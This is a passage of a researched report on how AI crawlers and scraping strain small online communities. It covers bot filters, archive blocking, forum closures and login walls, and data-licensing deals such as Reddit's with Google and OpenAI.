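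A filtering firm's mistakes can affect far more sites than a single forum's. If the firm misjudges an unusual browser, the person using that browser may have trouble on thousands of sites at once, and no single host can correct the error for all of them. If the firm's network fails, the sites that rely on it fail too, even if they were working. The firm also decides which crawlers count as respectable, and Cloudflare also sells hosts a way to charge crawlers for access.

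Cloudflare writes that bots and people are getting harder to tell apart, partly because new programs that visit sites for users don't behave like traditional browsers. A filter that looks for normal browser behavior may turn away a member who reads the forum through an AI assistant.

Hosts who avoid the big firms may depend on one programmer instead. Iaso has described Anubis as the equivalent of a second, badly paid full-time job. Iaso is also building a shared database of suspicious addresses, which might give small sites some of the knowledge Cloudflare gets from its customers. In August 2026 the database was still an early prototype.

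### Decoy pages

A host can also try to waste a crawler's time with decoy pages, which contain meaningless text and links to more decoy pages. The host hides the entrance from readers and forbids it in robots.txt, so only programs that ignore the file should reach it. The server can then keep sending them pages that take almost no work to produce, or ban their addresses. A ban achieves little against a scraper that changes its address after every few requests.

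Some scrapers have crawled near-duplicate pages on kernel.org for months, though these are real pages rather than decoys and take a lot of computing to generate. One commenter suspects that scrapers normally have safeguards against endless generated pages, but that kernel.org's pages get past them because each looks different from its neighbours. If so, a good decoy needs text that is varied but takes little computing to generate.

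Decoys can catch the wrong visitors. When Ryabitsev announced Anubis, someone asked why kernel.org hadn't chosen traps instead, and another person answered that search engines might drop the site. The rule in robots.txt should keep obedient search crawlers out of the traps, and a host can also exempt the addresses that search engines publish. Screen readers for blind people may still announce the hidden link. Decoys could also make scrapers distrust genuine offers of data. The programmer Simon Willison argued in the discussion with semiquaver that if sites had a standard version for scrapers, people who objected to scraping would fill theirs with junk and scrapers would stop using it.

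### Web archives and scholarly indexes

Defenses that look for human behavior also block useful programs. Techaro warns that Anubis may block the Internet Archive unless the host makes an exception. If the map forum forgot to add one and later closed, its last years of posts might be lost.

Other sites block the archive deliberately, because they fear that AI companies will copy their pages from it. In *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access*, Deck and Tameez (2026) found 382 news sites whose robots.txt disallowed at least one crawler associated with the archive, up from 241 in January. Of these, 342 were local, most of them American. In Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026), Mark Graham, who directs the archive's Wayback Machine, names Reddit among the sites that limit access. Reddit's posts, like a small forum's, come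 from unpaid members.

The rise from 241 to 382 probably overstates how fast the practice spread. Between the two counts, the journalists added crawler names to their list and checked some sites that weren't in the original database. About 80% of the January sites belonged to one company, USA Today Co., so roughly 190 of them may reflect a single decision. Some of the rules may do nothing, because they refuse a crawler name that Graham says the Wayback Machine doesn't use. But according to heise online's *Fighting AI training*, the archive appears to respect the refusals of papers such as *Le Monde* and *El País*, even though it announced in 2017 that it would no longer always follow robots.txt.

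No publisher has confirmed to Deck and Tameez that an AI company took its articles from the Wayback Machine. The archive limits bulk downloading, works with Cloudflare to monitor bots and allows its collections to be used only for scholarship and research. Publishers can reasonably doubt that these measures stop everyone, but blocking the archive is already clearly harming readers. More than 200 journalists signed a petition supporting the archive. One of them covers an area where local papers have closed and depends on their old articles. Techdirt's *Blocking The Internet Archive Won’t Stop AI* (2026) compares blocking the archive to a newspaper forbidding libraries to keep copies.

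Research collections that block crawlers can also shut out programs they want to admit. COAR (2025) reported that some institutions had blocked all automated access and accidentally shut out scholarly indexes, directories and aggregators. These services gather records from many collections so that researchers can search them together. A paper missing from them is still online, but fewer people will find it.

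COAR set up a task force to look for a way to stop harmful bots while keeping collections open. Its main conclusion was that there is no "silver bullet" (Shearer, *Dealing with AI Bots*). The task force expects both welcome and unwelcome bots to keep causing trouble. On its website, it describes the available defences, rates how well they work and invites hosts to add their experiences. In June 2026 OpenAIRE, a European organisation for open research, started its own working group on the same problem (OpenAIRE, *Addressing the Impact of AI Bots on Repositories*, 2026).

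## Communities that closed, or moved their writing behind a login

A host who runs out of ways to filter crawlers can still close the site to everyone or require a login. Most hosts explain the decision to members in a short notice, and many blame AI. These notices are good evidence of what a host withdrew and why, but they are seldom good evidence of who sent the traffic.

### A data mining forum that closed for good

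A small forum about data mining, the search for patterns in large datasets, closed in April 2025. Fournier-Viger (2025) explains why in *Unusual Web traffic and end of the forum*. The forum shared a server with its owner's other websites. The websites received about 3 million requests a month in 2024 and about 32 million in March 2025. Traffic peaked in early April at 6 million requests in one day, and on 7 April the main website was barely reachable all morning.

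More than 90% of the requests came from Brazil, through many addresses belonging to internet providers there. Fournier-Viger thought spam bots were probably trying to sign in and post advertisements, which they couldn't do because the owner approved every new account by hand. But the log fits scraping at least as well, because the requests were for many different pages of the forum, and a spam bot mainly needs the pages for registering and posting. Dozens of requests also arrived at the same moment from different addresses.

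Requests fell sharply after the closure, and the owner took this as confirmation that the forum had been attracting spam. Scrapers would also have left once there were no threads to copy. Automated traffic clearly prompted the closure, but this evidence doesn't show whether any of it was for AI.

The forum might have survived if more people had been using it. Few people had posted in recent years, and its owner didn't want to pay for a security service. The Julian Jaynes Society, whose forum discusses a theory of consciousness, reported nearly a million attempted visits a day. That is close to the data mining sites' average for March, though the two counts may not measure quite the same thing. The society's forum stayed open behind a stronger firewall and rate limits, and the society had members and donors to pay for the work.

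### Sites that closed for a few hours or days

EN World, the role-playing forum that had nearly 200,000 bots online at once, tried closing for short periods. *Tabletop news portal EN World fights server slowdowns under 90,000 AI bots* (Girdwood, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the forum's owner, Russ Morrissey, was still asking readers to be patient while the team blocked bots. On 5 October Morrissey shut the site until the next morning. On 8 October the site admitted only signed-in readers for part of the day, then reopened to everyone.

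Morrissey hoped scrapers would lose interest in a site that gave them nothing, but told Codega that closing "defeats the aim of having a site at all". Morrissey also resented AI companies for using the site's writing to answer their own users without sending the site any visitors. But the closures followed the load on the server rather than this complaint, and EN World reopened without any change in how AI companies used its posts.

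*Forum reduced availability* records that bots were so active on the map projection forum that its host, daan, couldn't post there. A day offline seemed to keep them away for a while, but they came back, and daan took the site down for most of a weekend. The next step was to admit only members and open the forum to the public from time to time. In *Forums taken private*, daan calls this a better solution than shutting down.

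Two American political forums also closed to guests for a while. On 19 November 2026, Free Republic, a conservative site, shut out everyone who wasn't signed in because its administrator suspected that AI trainers were scraping it through rented home connections. The administrator reversed the change by early afternoon, according to *Hornets Jamming Us Up* (Robinson, 2026). Democratic Underground, a site on the left, often switched to "members-only" during the day because its database kept failing, as its administrator, EarlG, describes in *AI crawlers and fetchers are blowing up websites* (justaprogressive, 2025). A database upgrade and later a stricter firewall reduced the problem. The bots had raised the site's server bills and lowered its advertising income, since advertisers don't want to pay for automated visits.

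The forum of a museum of HP calculators uses a program that automatically shuts out guests when the load gets too high and lets them back in later. The program sometimes stops new registrations too. The forum typically has about 20 members signed in, but since December 2024 it has had as many as 15,000 guests at a time. *Forum has been very slow 2 days now* (Persson, 2025) includes a copy of the forum's notice, which describes these guests as probable AI training bots but adds that "we have no direct way of knowing what a bot wants".

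Persson's thread is from a computer chess forum where members had been trying to explain slow pages by the number of visitors online. One member found the site fast with 3,988 visitors, and another found it extremely slow with 198. A large number of guests therefore doesn't prove that they are causing the slowdown.

### Login walls that stayed up

Other hosts shut out guests indefinitely. In June 2025, the poetry forum Eratosphere began requiring a login to read its workshops, where members criticise each other's drafts. The administrator gives two reasons in *Workshop Forums Now Require Login for Access* (Pepple, 2025): Google seemed to be ignoring an instruction to keep the workshops out of its index, and AI companies were sending thousands of bots.

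The overload had been worse a couple of months earlier, when the number of bots online rose from under 1,000 to over 100,000 and the database kept crashing. Pepple then blocked nine countries, which brought the number below 10,000 and ended the frequent crashes. The server could handle the traffic by the time the login wall went up, so the objection to indexing and AI use was probably a bigger reason for the wall than the load.

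In most notices the two complaints are harder to separate. The support forum of the programming tool LLBLGen Pro ended anonymous reading in January 2026. In *Anonymous access to forums has been switched off*, Bouma (2026) complains that crawlers ignored the files meant to keep them out and wasted bandwidth. TaigaNet, a forum for users of a simulator program, closed most of its boards to guests in April 2025. According to *Forum visibility now restricted to registered members only* (Bill, 2025), its owner blamed networks of scrapers that regularly read every post to train AI. When one member replied that they had never experienced such abuse, the owner explained that members would notice only slower pages and a strange number of guests.

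A login wall may not stop bots from overloading a site. Textkit, the forum for ancient Greek and Latin, turned off most of its IP address bans and made most boards private. For every 20 to 30 signed-in members, it then counted about 5,000 anonymous visitors and 100,000 bot requests from 80,000 addresses. According to Textkit's *Private forums, no more IP filtering*, the load still took down the forum's search for a couple of days. Search recovered after the administrator blocked the 1,500 groups of neighbouring addresses that had sent the most bot traffic.

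Bots can keep requesting pages after a community moves its writing behind a login. Sending a login page takes the server less work than sending a long thread, and many scrapers may eventually give up, but until they do, the server has to answer every request. In *AI and older websites*, a discussion among readers of the technology newsletter TidBITS, someone who helps with a nonprofit's site notes that even refusing all these requests is a burden.

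ListenBrainz restricted access more selectively in December 2025. Other programs can request its data through an API, without loading a web page. MetaBrainz (2025) began to require a token, a code that identifies the user, for one heavily used API function that looks up recordings. It also required a login for LB Radio, which generates playlists, and removed three functions meant for debugging. Scrapers were only part of the reason for the removals, since MetaBrainz already planned to replace those functions.

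MetaBrainz gives its data away, so its only complaint about crawlers was overload. A token doesn't stop anyone from using the data, but it lets the host see which account is sending too many requests. MetaBrainz made the changes without notice, which caused problems for people who had written programs for the old interface.

### Archive of Our Own and the 12.6 million works

The 2025 dispute at Archive of Our Own was about the copying of writers' work, not slow pages. The user nyuuzyou uploaded 12.6 million works to Hugging Face, along with the writers' usernames, the characters and the tags. Fanlore lists six other platforms whose members' art or writing nyuuzyou had collected.

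The Verge's *Fanfiction writers battle AI, one scrape at a time* helps explain the anger. Fan writers share their stories for free and have unspoken rules against charging for fan fiction or stealing another person's work. They didn't think that letting anyone read their stories gave others permission to take them.

Hugging Face disabled the dataset after a takedown notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the US law copyright holders use to get material removed from websites. nyuuzyou filed a counter-notice and uploaded copies to ModelScope, a Chinese site for sharing models and data, and to a personal website in Russia. The ModelScope copy disappeared within hours, but the other stayed up. The disabled Hugging Face page still showed 2,244 downloads in a month, and the takedown did not affect copies people had already saved.

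Some Hugging Face users defended the dataset. One, hikitoxin, argued that the archive had no right to demand its removal because the writers own their stories. Another, Kalomaze, thought the writers were attacking the wrong target, since large AI companies reveal much less about their data. Kalomaze had a point. The writers could object to this dataset only because nyuuzyou had published it, and a company that had quietly copied the same 12.6 million works might never have heard from them. That is a reason to ask companies for more openness, but it doesn't mean the writers consented to nyuuzyou's use of their work.

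Many writers responded by restricting their works to registered users. Only signed-in users can open a restricted work or find it in the archive's search, as Fanlore's *Restricted Work* explains. The Organization for Transformative Works had already suggested this in 2023, but warned that it wouldn't stop every scraper. Restricting works would have kept them from nyuuzyou, who collected only public works, but a scraper with an account could still reach them.

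The archive's setting lets writers choose for their own stories, but a forum's host decides for everyone. In *DON'T FEED THE AI*, a member of the security forum MalwareTips asked for a login wall after seeing AI use the forum to answer questions. The member was told that the forum was using Cloudflare to block AI bots instead.

A host who restricts access because of overload can lift the restriction when traffic falls, as EN World and Free Republic did. Lower traffic gives the fan writers no reason to reopen their stories, because they never objected to the load.

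### decomp.dev and AI that does the members' work

AI caused a different kind of trouble at decomp.dev, a site that tracks attempts to decompile video games. Decompiling means reconstructing readable source code from a finished game. The most demanding version, matching decompilation, requires the new code to produce exactly the same machine code as the original. Doing this for a medium-sized game used to take a group of volunteers years. Luke Street, a hobbyist known as encounter, created the site in 2024 and gave each project a progress bar to keep its volunteers motivated.

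In October 2026 Street announced that AI had broken the community side of decompilation. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reported that decomp.dev had closed, but the closure was partial. Kicevski (2026), in *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the Community*, explains that the site closed its public index and stopped accepting new projects, but still tracks existing ones and keeps their pages and histories online.

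Street objected to what people were doing with the projects' unfinished code, not to crawlers. The projects publish it so that others can help, but outsiders had begun to copy a project, have AI "finish" it and give little or nothing back to the people who had started it. Others raced to release barely working PC versions of games that the volunteers were still decompiling. The progress bars had been fun when every fraction of a percent took real effort, but they had turned the work into what Street called "a hollow numbers game".

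Street doesn't consider AI itself the main problem. VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) quotes the view that AI "can expedite the decompilation process in a significant way" when people use it properly. According to Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index*, Street found that models in early 2026 still needed a lot of correction. They sometimes produced the right machine code only by using source code that no game developer would plausibly have written. Later models were much better. The extra attention had also brought some sincere contributors.

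Tiredness was also a reason. Someone would have had to set a standard for good decompilations and enforce it across hundreds of projects, and Street, who ran the site alone, had neither the energy nor the desire to do it. The projects' code was open, so anyone could copy it without asking, but the volunteers had expected people who used it to help in return, and that expectation was no longer met.

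AI can also give volunteers more work. Jazzband, a group that maintained software together, let everyone who joined change its code directly. In March 2026, Jannis Leidel said that a flood of AI-written contributions had made this unsafe and that Jazzband was closing (quoted in Willison, 2026). Leidel estimated that one in ten AI-written changes meets a project's standards.

### Lost visitors

None of these hosts closed because readers were getting their answers from AI assistants. Discourse warned forums in May 2026 that this could happen, but the clearest example is a company, Tailwind Labs, which finds customers for its paid products through the documentation for its free web design tool. Its chief executive, quoted by Willison (2026), said that traffic to the documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by nearly 80%, although more people than ever were using the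 tool.

A forum with no products to sell would suffer more slowly, and its host might close it after some years for lack of use, which was part of the reason the owner of the data mining forum closed it. That owner didn't mention AI assistants as a reason for the decline. Their effect would have been hard to detect, because a server's log shows an overload but not the people who ask an assistant instead of visiting. The decline of Stack Overflow, a far larger site for programmers' questions, is better documented.

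### Causes that have nothing to do with AI

Forums were closing long before AI crawlers arrived, and many still close for ordinary reasons. TuxDigital's *This Forum is Being Shutdown Soon* lists little use, running costs and inactive moderators. The owner's AI moderation tools had cut spam from hundreds of messages a day to hundreds a month, but this still left too much work for one person.

Some sites also cited software problems when they closed. Access to Insight, a library of Buddhist texts, announced that it would close on 1 April 2026 because it could no longer reliably maintain its outdated technology. A commenter on *AccessToInsight.org is closing down* doubted this explanation, arguing that few websites are simpler. *Forum Offline*, from the software company Bruji, attributes its forum's closure to bots and a suspected fault in the forum program phpBB, which appeared at the same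 time. The company was waiting for an update before reopening the forum.

Members also leave for bigger platforms. In *Independent Spaces for RPG Discourse*, an EN World member calls Reddit the de facto forum service for most companies and complains that its users rarely look elsewhere. The chat service Discord also attracts communities because many people already have an account and nobody has to run a server. EN World's publisher has a Discord community, and Morrissey used it to tell people about the bots. The owner of the data mining forum considered replacing it with a Reddit or WhatsApp group.

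British hosts had a legal reason as well. The UK's Online Safety Act requires sites where users can post to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, with fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In December 2024 the host of LFGSS, a London cycling forum, announced it would close because of the Act. The duties took effect in March 2025, just as requests to the data mining forum rose tenfold. If a British forum disappeared that spring without explanation, the law or the bots could have been the cause.

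### What a count of closures would need

Nobody seems to have published a systematic count of small communities that closed or put up login walls because of AI. The cases here can't replace one, because they include only communities whose hosts wrote a notice. A forum that vanished when its owner stopped paying for hosting may have left no explanation.

A good count would start from a list of forums, wikis and archives that were online before the surge in crawling, perhaps taken from old Common Crawl collections. Researchers would revisit each one without signing in and record whether it was open, private or gone. They would have to visit often, because Free Republic's wall stood for about half a day and a monthly check would have had about a 1 in 60 chance of noticing it. They would also need to check some sites by hand, because a filter that blocks their program could make an open forum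 look closed.

The researchers would then need the closure rate from earlier years. Suppose 50 of 1,000 forums closed in a typical year before the surge and 80 in a year after it. Even if all 80 hosts mentioned bots, only about 30 closures would be above the usual number, and the Online Safety Act or the move to Reddit might explain some of those. Server logs and interviews could help separate the causes.

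Archive of Our Own could provide unusually good figures on writers who withdrew their work. In 2021 the Organization for Transformative Works released data on the archive's works, including whether each was restricted to logged-in users. A second release could show how many of those works have since been restricted, but connecting the changes with the dataset of April 2025 would require the date of each one.

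### What a login wall costs a community

When a forum goes private, search engines can no longer read it, which daan regretted. Googlebot also collects pages for Google's Gemini models, but daan had no good way to know whether it did.

People who find a forum may not understand why they can't read it. Hummy.tv limits how many guests and robots can visit at once, so a person who arrives at a busy time sees a message telling them to log in. In *How do I view the forum as guest?*, a member asks for the message to give a reason. Textkit left a few boards public and added an announcement that only guests can see. Its login wall may also have broken one regular's news feed of new posts, which stopped working at about that time.

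Physics Forums once found that requiring a login could attract members. According to quantumdude in *Browsing while not logged in Forbidden?*, the administrator turned off guest access at about 11 a.m. as an experiment, partly to save bandwidth, and reported later that day that 23 people had joined. The administrator expected a record number of sign-ups, but nobody reported how many of the 23 stayed. The experiment also took place in the forum's early years, when people had fewer alternatives. The EN World member who complained about Reddit thinks that having to open another account on an unfamiliar site now puts most people off.

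Some members prefer a private forum. Many poetry magazines refuse poems that have already appeared in public, but some make an exception for password-protected sites, so one Eratosphere member promised to share better poems in the workshops once they required a login. But members can also trust a login too much. A Democratic Underground user who had run private forums warned that people post addresses, phone numbers and complaints about their employers there, forgetting that every other member can read them.

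In *AI and older websites*, a board member of a charity that supports survivors of abuse explains that the charity closed its public forum a couple of years earlier because screening out bots and malicious users took more work than its volunteers could manage. About 3,000 people still use its private forum. The board is discussing whether to close that too, since a data breach could expose what members have told each other in confidence.

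Login walls also keep out people who want to preserve a community's writing. *Techlore shut down its forum* describes how people used the Wayback Machine and other tools to save the privacy forum's public threads when it was about to close. If those threads had required a login, only members could have saved them. Archive Team, a group of volunteers who copy websites before they disappear, lists a fan archive as endangered on its page *Archive of Our Own* because the archive's writers often delete their stories. A writer who restricts a story to keep it from AI companies also makes it harder for these volunteers to save, though some writers may not want a copy they can't delete.

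## Licensing deals and who is paid

Some platforms are large enough to sell AI developers the access that smaller sites try to block. Reddit has signed licences with Google and OpenAI worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Vargas (2026), in *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google*, reports that Reddit planned to start testing a login-only mode in the last quarter of 2026, partly to keep AI from scraping its posts. A login wall also protects Reddit's licensing business, because developers have less reason to pay for posts they can scrape. Hobby forums put up login walls too, but they rarely have a buyer for access to their posts.

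### What Google and OpenAI bought from Reddit

Reddit revealed its first big licences in February 2024, as it prepared to go public. 9to5Mac quotes the filing, which values the contracts signed that January at $203.0 million over two to three years, including at least $66.4 million in 2024. 404 Media cites a Reuters report that Google would pay $60 million a year. The newsletter *Reddit's Structured Approach to Unstructured Data* attributes all $66 million to Google, but the filing refers to more than one arrangement, so the Reuters figure seems more likely.

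Customers get quarterly data transfers and continuous access to Reddit's API, so they don't have to crawl the site page by page. According to mythos.one's *Reddit's Data Licensing Deals*, Google said the agreement didn't change how it uses pages its crawler can already reach. Google could therefore pay for fast, orderly delivery without conceding that it needed permission to use Reddit's public pages.

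OpenAI made its own agreement with Reddit in May 2024, and neither company published the price. OpenAI uses Reddit's API to bring Reddit posts into ChatGPT and other products. In return, Reddit can build AI features on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI became an advertising partner.

Reddit counts licensing as "other revenue", together with smaller items such as subscriptions. Reddit (2026) reports that this category grew from $15.2 million in 2023 to $114.7 million in 2024 and $140.0 million in 2025, about 6% of the company's revenue that year. Reddit expected another $143.7 million from long-term contracts it had already signed, mostly content licences. Only $24.8 million of that was for 2027, so the income will shrink quickly unless customers renew.

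It isn't clear whether Reddit's AI licensing deals will continue. In July 2026, International Business Times' *Reddit Is Reportedly Not Renewing an AI Deal With Google* (2026) described reports that Reddit would not extend its agreement with Google. Reddit presented its results at the end of that month without announcing a new licence, and its shares fell 21% in a day. The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) quotes Reddit's chief operating officer, Jen Wong, as saying the company was still talking to its partners.

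Reddit's executives now want more than licence fees. They would also like chatbots to name Reddit as the source of an answer and send people to the site. *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026) helps explain why. Advertising brought in $847 million in the third quarter of 2026, against $48 million for everything else. Visits from search engines were falling, and Reddit warned that it could lose more than a tenth of its 130 million daily users by the end of the year. If a licence kept those users away, Reddit could lose more in advertising revenue than it earned in fees.

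### What reaches Reddit's members and moderators

The announced terms include no payment to the people who write the posts or the volunteers who moderate them. Reddit acknowledges in its *Form 10-Q* (2025) that its moderation depends on those volunteers.

The closest thing to a reward was an invitation to buy shares when Reddit went public. According to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Reddit ipo public offering shares power users*, Reddit first invited members it had chosen for their contributions to community programmes, then people with at least 200,000 karma (a score based on other users' votes) or at least 5,000 actions as a moderator. Reddit's *Form 10-Q* (2024) gives the price as $34 a share. At the end of July 2026, even after the sudden fall, a share was worth $140.67.

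Members who bought and held their shares did very well, but they had to risk their own money. A moderator with no savings got nothing for the same work. Reddit also reserved 1.3 million shares, worth about $44 million at the offering price, to fund community projects, though this money isn't a portion of the licence fees.

An equal split of the fees wouldn't give any one user much. If Reddit had divided all its other revenue for the third quarter of 2026 among its daily users, each would have received about 37 cents, which would hardly be worth the trouble of paying out. But a community with 100,000 daily users would have had $37,000 to spend together, enough to pay for moderation tools or some professional help.

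### Stack Overflow and the answers its members tried to delete

Stack Overflow sells programmers' questions and answers through a similar arrangement. ITPro describes the company's OverflowAPI as a subscription service that gives AI companies the site's public data to train their models. Google Cloud made an earlier deal involving its Gemini models, according to TechRadar's *Stack Overflow signs deal with OpenAI to strengthen models on its data*. OpenAI made its deal in May 2024.

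OpenAI announced that it would use the service to improve its models and would credit the Stack Overflow community in ChatGPT. Stack Overflow would use OpenAI's models to develop its own AI tools. The announcements describe no payment to members, who would get credit and perhaps a better site.

ChatGPT can credit a page by linking to it when it looks up an answer, but a model trained on millions of answers usually can't trace a particular sentence to the ones that shaped it. Some members asked how Stack Overflow could guarantee credit in that case. They had a claim to credit before the deal, because the site publishes their answers under a Creative Commons licence that requires anyone who republishes them to name the author.

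Several members tried to withdraw their work. One, a game developer called Ben, described the attempt on the social network Mastodon. Stack Overflow doesn't let authors delete an answer that the asker has accepted, so Ben replaced popular answers with a protest message. Within an hour, Ben said, moderators had restored the text and suspended the account for seven days.

Stack Overflow's rules treat such edits as vandalism, and its terms don't let members revoke the licence they gave when they posted. There is good reason for this, since deleting an answer hurts every programmer who needs it but hardly affects OpenAI, which may have copied it years earlier. But the rules left Ben no way to refuse a sale that nobody had mentioned when he wrote his answers. The company could have offered members a setting to keep their answers online but out of future deliveries. The open licence would still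 have let developers take those answers elsewhere, but Stack Overflow wouldn't have been selling them.

### Wikimedia Enterprise

Wikipedia's text is free for anyone to reuse under its licence, so the Wikimedia Foundation charges for a service that delivers the data faster and in larger volumes than scraping. For Wikipedia's 25th birthday in January 2026, that service, Wikimedia Enterprise (2026), named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as partners for the first time. The others on its list were Google, Ecosia, Nomic, Pleias, ProRata and Reef Media. The foundation didn't disclose what each partner pays.

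Editors get no money from these contracts, but the income helps fund the nonprofit foundation that hosts their work instead of going to shareholders. Volunteers may find that easier to accept than Reddit's arrangement, although they could still object to helping companies whose chatbots compete with Wikipedia for readers.

The service also deals directly with the cost of crawling, because Wikipedia's public servers don't have to answer the requests that customers send to the paid feed. The list of partners doesn't show how much crawling this has prevented, since a company may buy the feed while another of its teams still scrapes. The foundation could find out by comparing each customer's known crawler traffic before and after the contract.

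### Why small hosts rarely get a deal

The map forum has far less to bargain with than Reddit. If it had 500,000 pages, they would be about 0.02% of the 2.14 billion that Common Crawl collected in August 2026. A developer that left them out would probably never notice. Even if the forum were the best source in the world on obscure projections, someone at the developer would have to know that and spend time negotiating a licence. Reddit can also threaten to sue a company that takes its posts without a licence, but a hobbyist can't afford a lawsuit.

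Even with a willing buyer, daan couldn't sell the posts unless the forum's terms allowed it, because members usually own what they write. New terms might cover future posts, but daan would still have to ask the members who wrote the old ones. The buyer's lawyers would probably want daan to guarantee that the forum had the necessary rights, and that guarantee could expose daan to claims far larger than the fee.

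The buyer may also already have the posts, from Common Crawl or a company that sells scraped data. The forum's advantage is its new posts, and a quiet forum doesn't have many.

Companies that own many forums are in a stronger position. The Canadian company VerticalScope owns more than a thousand online communities, many of them about cars and other hobbies. It could license all of them to an AI developer under one contract. That would solve the problem of size, but the fee would go to VerticalScope, and members and moderators would get only what it chose to share. Because the company earns much of its money from advertising, it would also have to consider, as Reddit does, whether an AI product trained on the forums would take away their visitors.

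### What a forum of 500,000 pages could earn

There is no standard price for a forum page. Chowdhury's proposal for terms.txt, the file in which a site can state separate terms for each use, includes an illustrative price of $0.002 per training request. At that price, a developer that copied all 500,000 pages once would pay $1,000.

Suppose the forum's server costs $100 a month and daan spends three hours a week on administration. At $25 an hour, that time is worth $3,900 a year, so the forum costs $5,100 a year to run. Suppose also that five developers each buy the whole archive in the first year, then pay only for the 25,000 pages that are new or changed.

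| | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Pages sold to each developer | 500,000 | 25,000 |
| Income from each developer | $1,000 | $50 |
| Income from five developers | $5,000 | $250 |
| Server | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Administration | $3,900 | $3,900 |
| Result | –$100 | –$4,850 |

The forum almost breaks even for a year with five customers, but the income from one doesn't cover the server. From the second year on, the forum would have to charge about 4 cents a page, 20 times higher, to cover all its costs. Four hours of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour would cost $1,200, more than the first sale brings in.

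Google's reported payments to Reddit imply a much higher price. Reddit had about a billion posts when it filed to go public, so $60 million a year comes to 6 cents per post, including the comments below it. A post with its comments is roughly comparable to a forum thread. If each of the map forum's pages were a thread and Google paid the same rate, daan would receive $30,000 a year, enough to pay for the server and a part-time administrator. But a small forum can't expect the same rate just because its posts are as good, since Google was buying a constant supply of new discussion on nearly every subject from a company that could threaten to withhold it.

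The load itself costs little to serve. If the $100 server has four processor cores, each second of one core's time costs about a thousandth of a cent. At $0.002, even a page that takes a full second to build would earn about 200 times that. So a very low price would cover the electricity and hardware, provided the crawlers paid it and spread out their visits. It wouldn't pay for daan's evenings or make up for the members who give up because they can't open the forum when a thousand requests arrive at once.

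### Pay-per-crawl and pay-per-use

Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl is meant to let sites make small sales without negotiating. A site decides whether to admit, charge or block each AI crawler that Cloudflare can identify. If the crawler has to pay, it receives a "402 Payment Required" response with a price instead of the page. It can then accept the price and request the page again, or leave. Cloudflare handles the payment, so daan wouldn't have to invoice five developers.

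A system that charges crawlers for access makes sales cheaper to arrange, but it doesn't give the host any more right to sell members' posts. It also can't charge scrapers disguised as ordinary visitors. Developers whose crawlers identify themselves could avoid the charge by switching to residential proxies, though a large developer might not want the scandal.

The scheme entered a private beta in July 2025, and Chowdhury still listed it as a beta in September 2026. By then Cloudflare had begun to change it through an experiment called Pay Per Use, in which a site earns money when its content appears in an AI answer, regardless of how many times the crawler fetched it. Cloudflare considers the number of fetches a poor measure of what content is worth. Its partners in the experiment are Ceramic.ai and You.com, which are much smaller than OpenAI or Google.

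Paying for use makes sense for a news article that hundreds of people ask about in one day, but it's less helpful to a host with an overloaded server. A training crawler could copy the whole map forum, including thousands of threads that no assistant ever cites, and the forum would earn nothing for serving those threads. A good system might need both a small charge for each request and a payment for use.

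Cloudflare also planned to change its default settings for new customers from 15 September 2026. On pages with advertising, the new default would block AI crawlers used for training and for agents unless the owner chose otherwise. This could let sites sell access to those pages, since developers would no longer get them for free. Many hobby forums carry no advertising, however, so the default wouldn't cover them.

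### Collective licences and voluntary support

The RSL Collective is a nonprofit that accompanies Really Simple Licensing, the format that attaches licence terms to robots.txt. It is modelled on the societies that collect royalties for songwriters. Sites join for free, and the collective negotiates with developers on their behalf and distributes the income. Reddit, Yahoo and Medium supported the launch in September 2025, but no major AI developer had agreed to pay at that point. More members strengthen the collective's bargaining position, but they receive no income from it until developers sign.

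The fund would also have to be large. At $100 million a year, divided equally over 10 billion pages, it would pay 1 cent a page. The map forum would receive $5,000, almost exactly what it costs to run. A collective that paid by readership, or by how often AI answers used a page, would send most of the money to big publishers and leave the forum with very little.

MetaBrainz gives MusicBrainz's data away instead of selling licences, but it asks companies that use the data commercially to contribute to its costs. It also runs a live feed of changes, so companies can update their copies without downloading everything again. This is useful to music services because new albums come out every week. The volunteers knew from the start that they were giving the data away, so MetaBrainz can accept money without selling something they meant to keep.

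The same model would suit a wiki or a database better than a forum of old discussions, because old discussions don't need updating. It also works only if companies choose it over scraping. The scrapers that overloaded MetaBrainz ignored a free download, so a high price can't have put them off. For any payment scheme, getting companies to notice the offer may be a bigger obstacle than the size of the fee.

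### Whether payment favours the largest companies

If developers have to pay for access, the richest ones will have the best data. A university lab or a new company can't spend $60 million a year on Reddit's data, as Google can. The sellers are likely to be large too, because they can afford lawyers and have enough text to be worth a contract. Small communities could then end up with a more closed public web while the money goes to Reddit.

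Supporters of payment can reply that free access isn't equal either. Few sites are willing to block Googlebot, even though it also collects pages for AI. Cloudflare, which has a commercial interest in the argument, estimates that this gives Google about twice as much access to information as the leading AI companies have. Volunteer hosts also pay for the servers that developers of every size use for free.

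Charging crawlers doesn't have to exclude researchers. In Chowdhury's sample file, archives read articles for free while training crawlers pay, and a host could add a free allowance for universities and small developers. But hosts would have difficulty telling these groups apart, since a crawler's stated purpose may be false. Many communities could more cheaply charge only for heavy use. A researcher could then slowly collect a few thousand pages for free, while a company that wants half a million within a day would pay for the trouble it causes.

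This answers the objection fairly well for payments that cover delivery, but not for deals like Reddit's, which are valuable partly because other people are kept out. The more Reddit restricts public reading, the more a licence is worth, and the harder it becomes for a small developer to do without one.

### Credit, links, hosting and engineering help

A developer can also give communities something other than money, such as credit. Credit costs little and many contributors value it, but a name below an AI answer brings in few readers. Chowdhury describes a Pew Research Center study that recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked on one of its cited sources in only 1% of visits.

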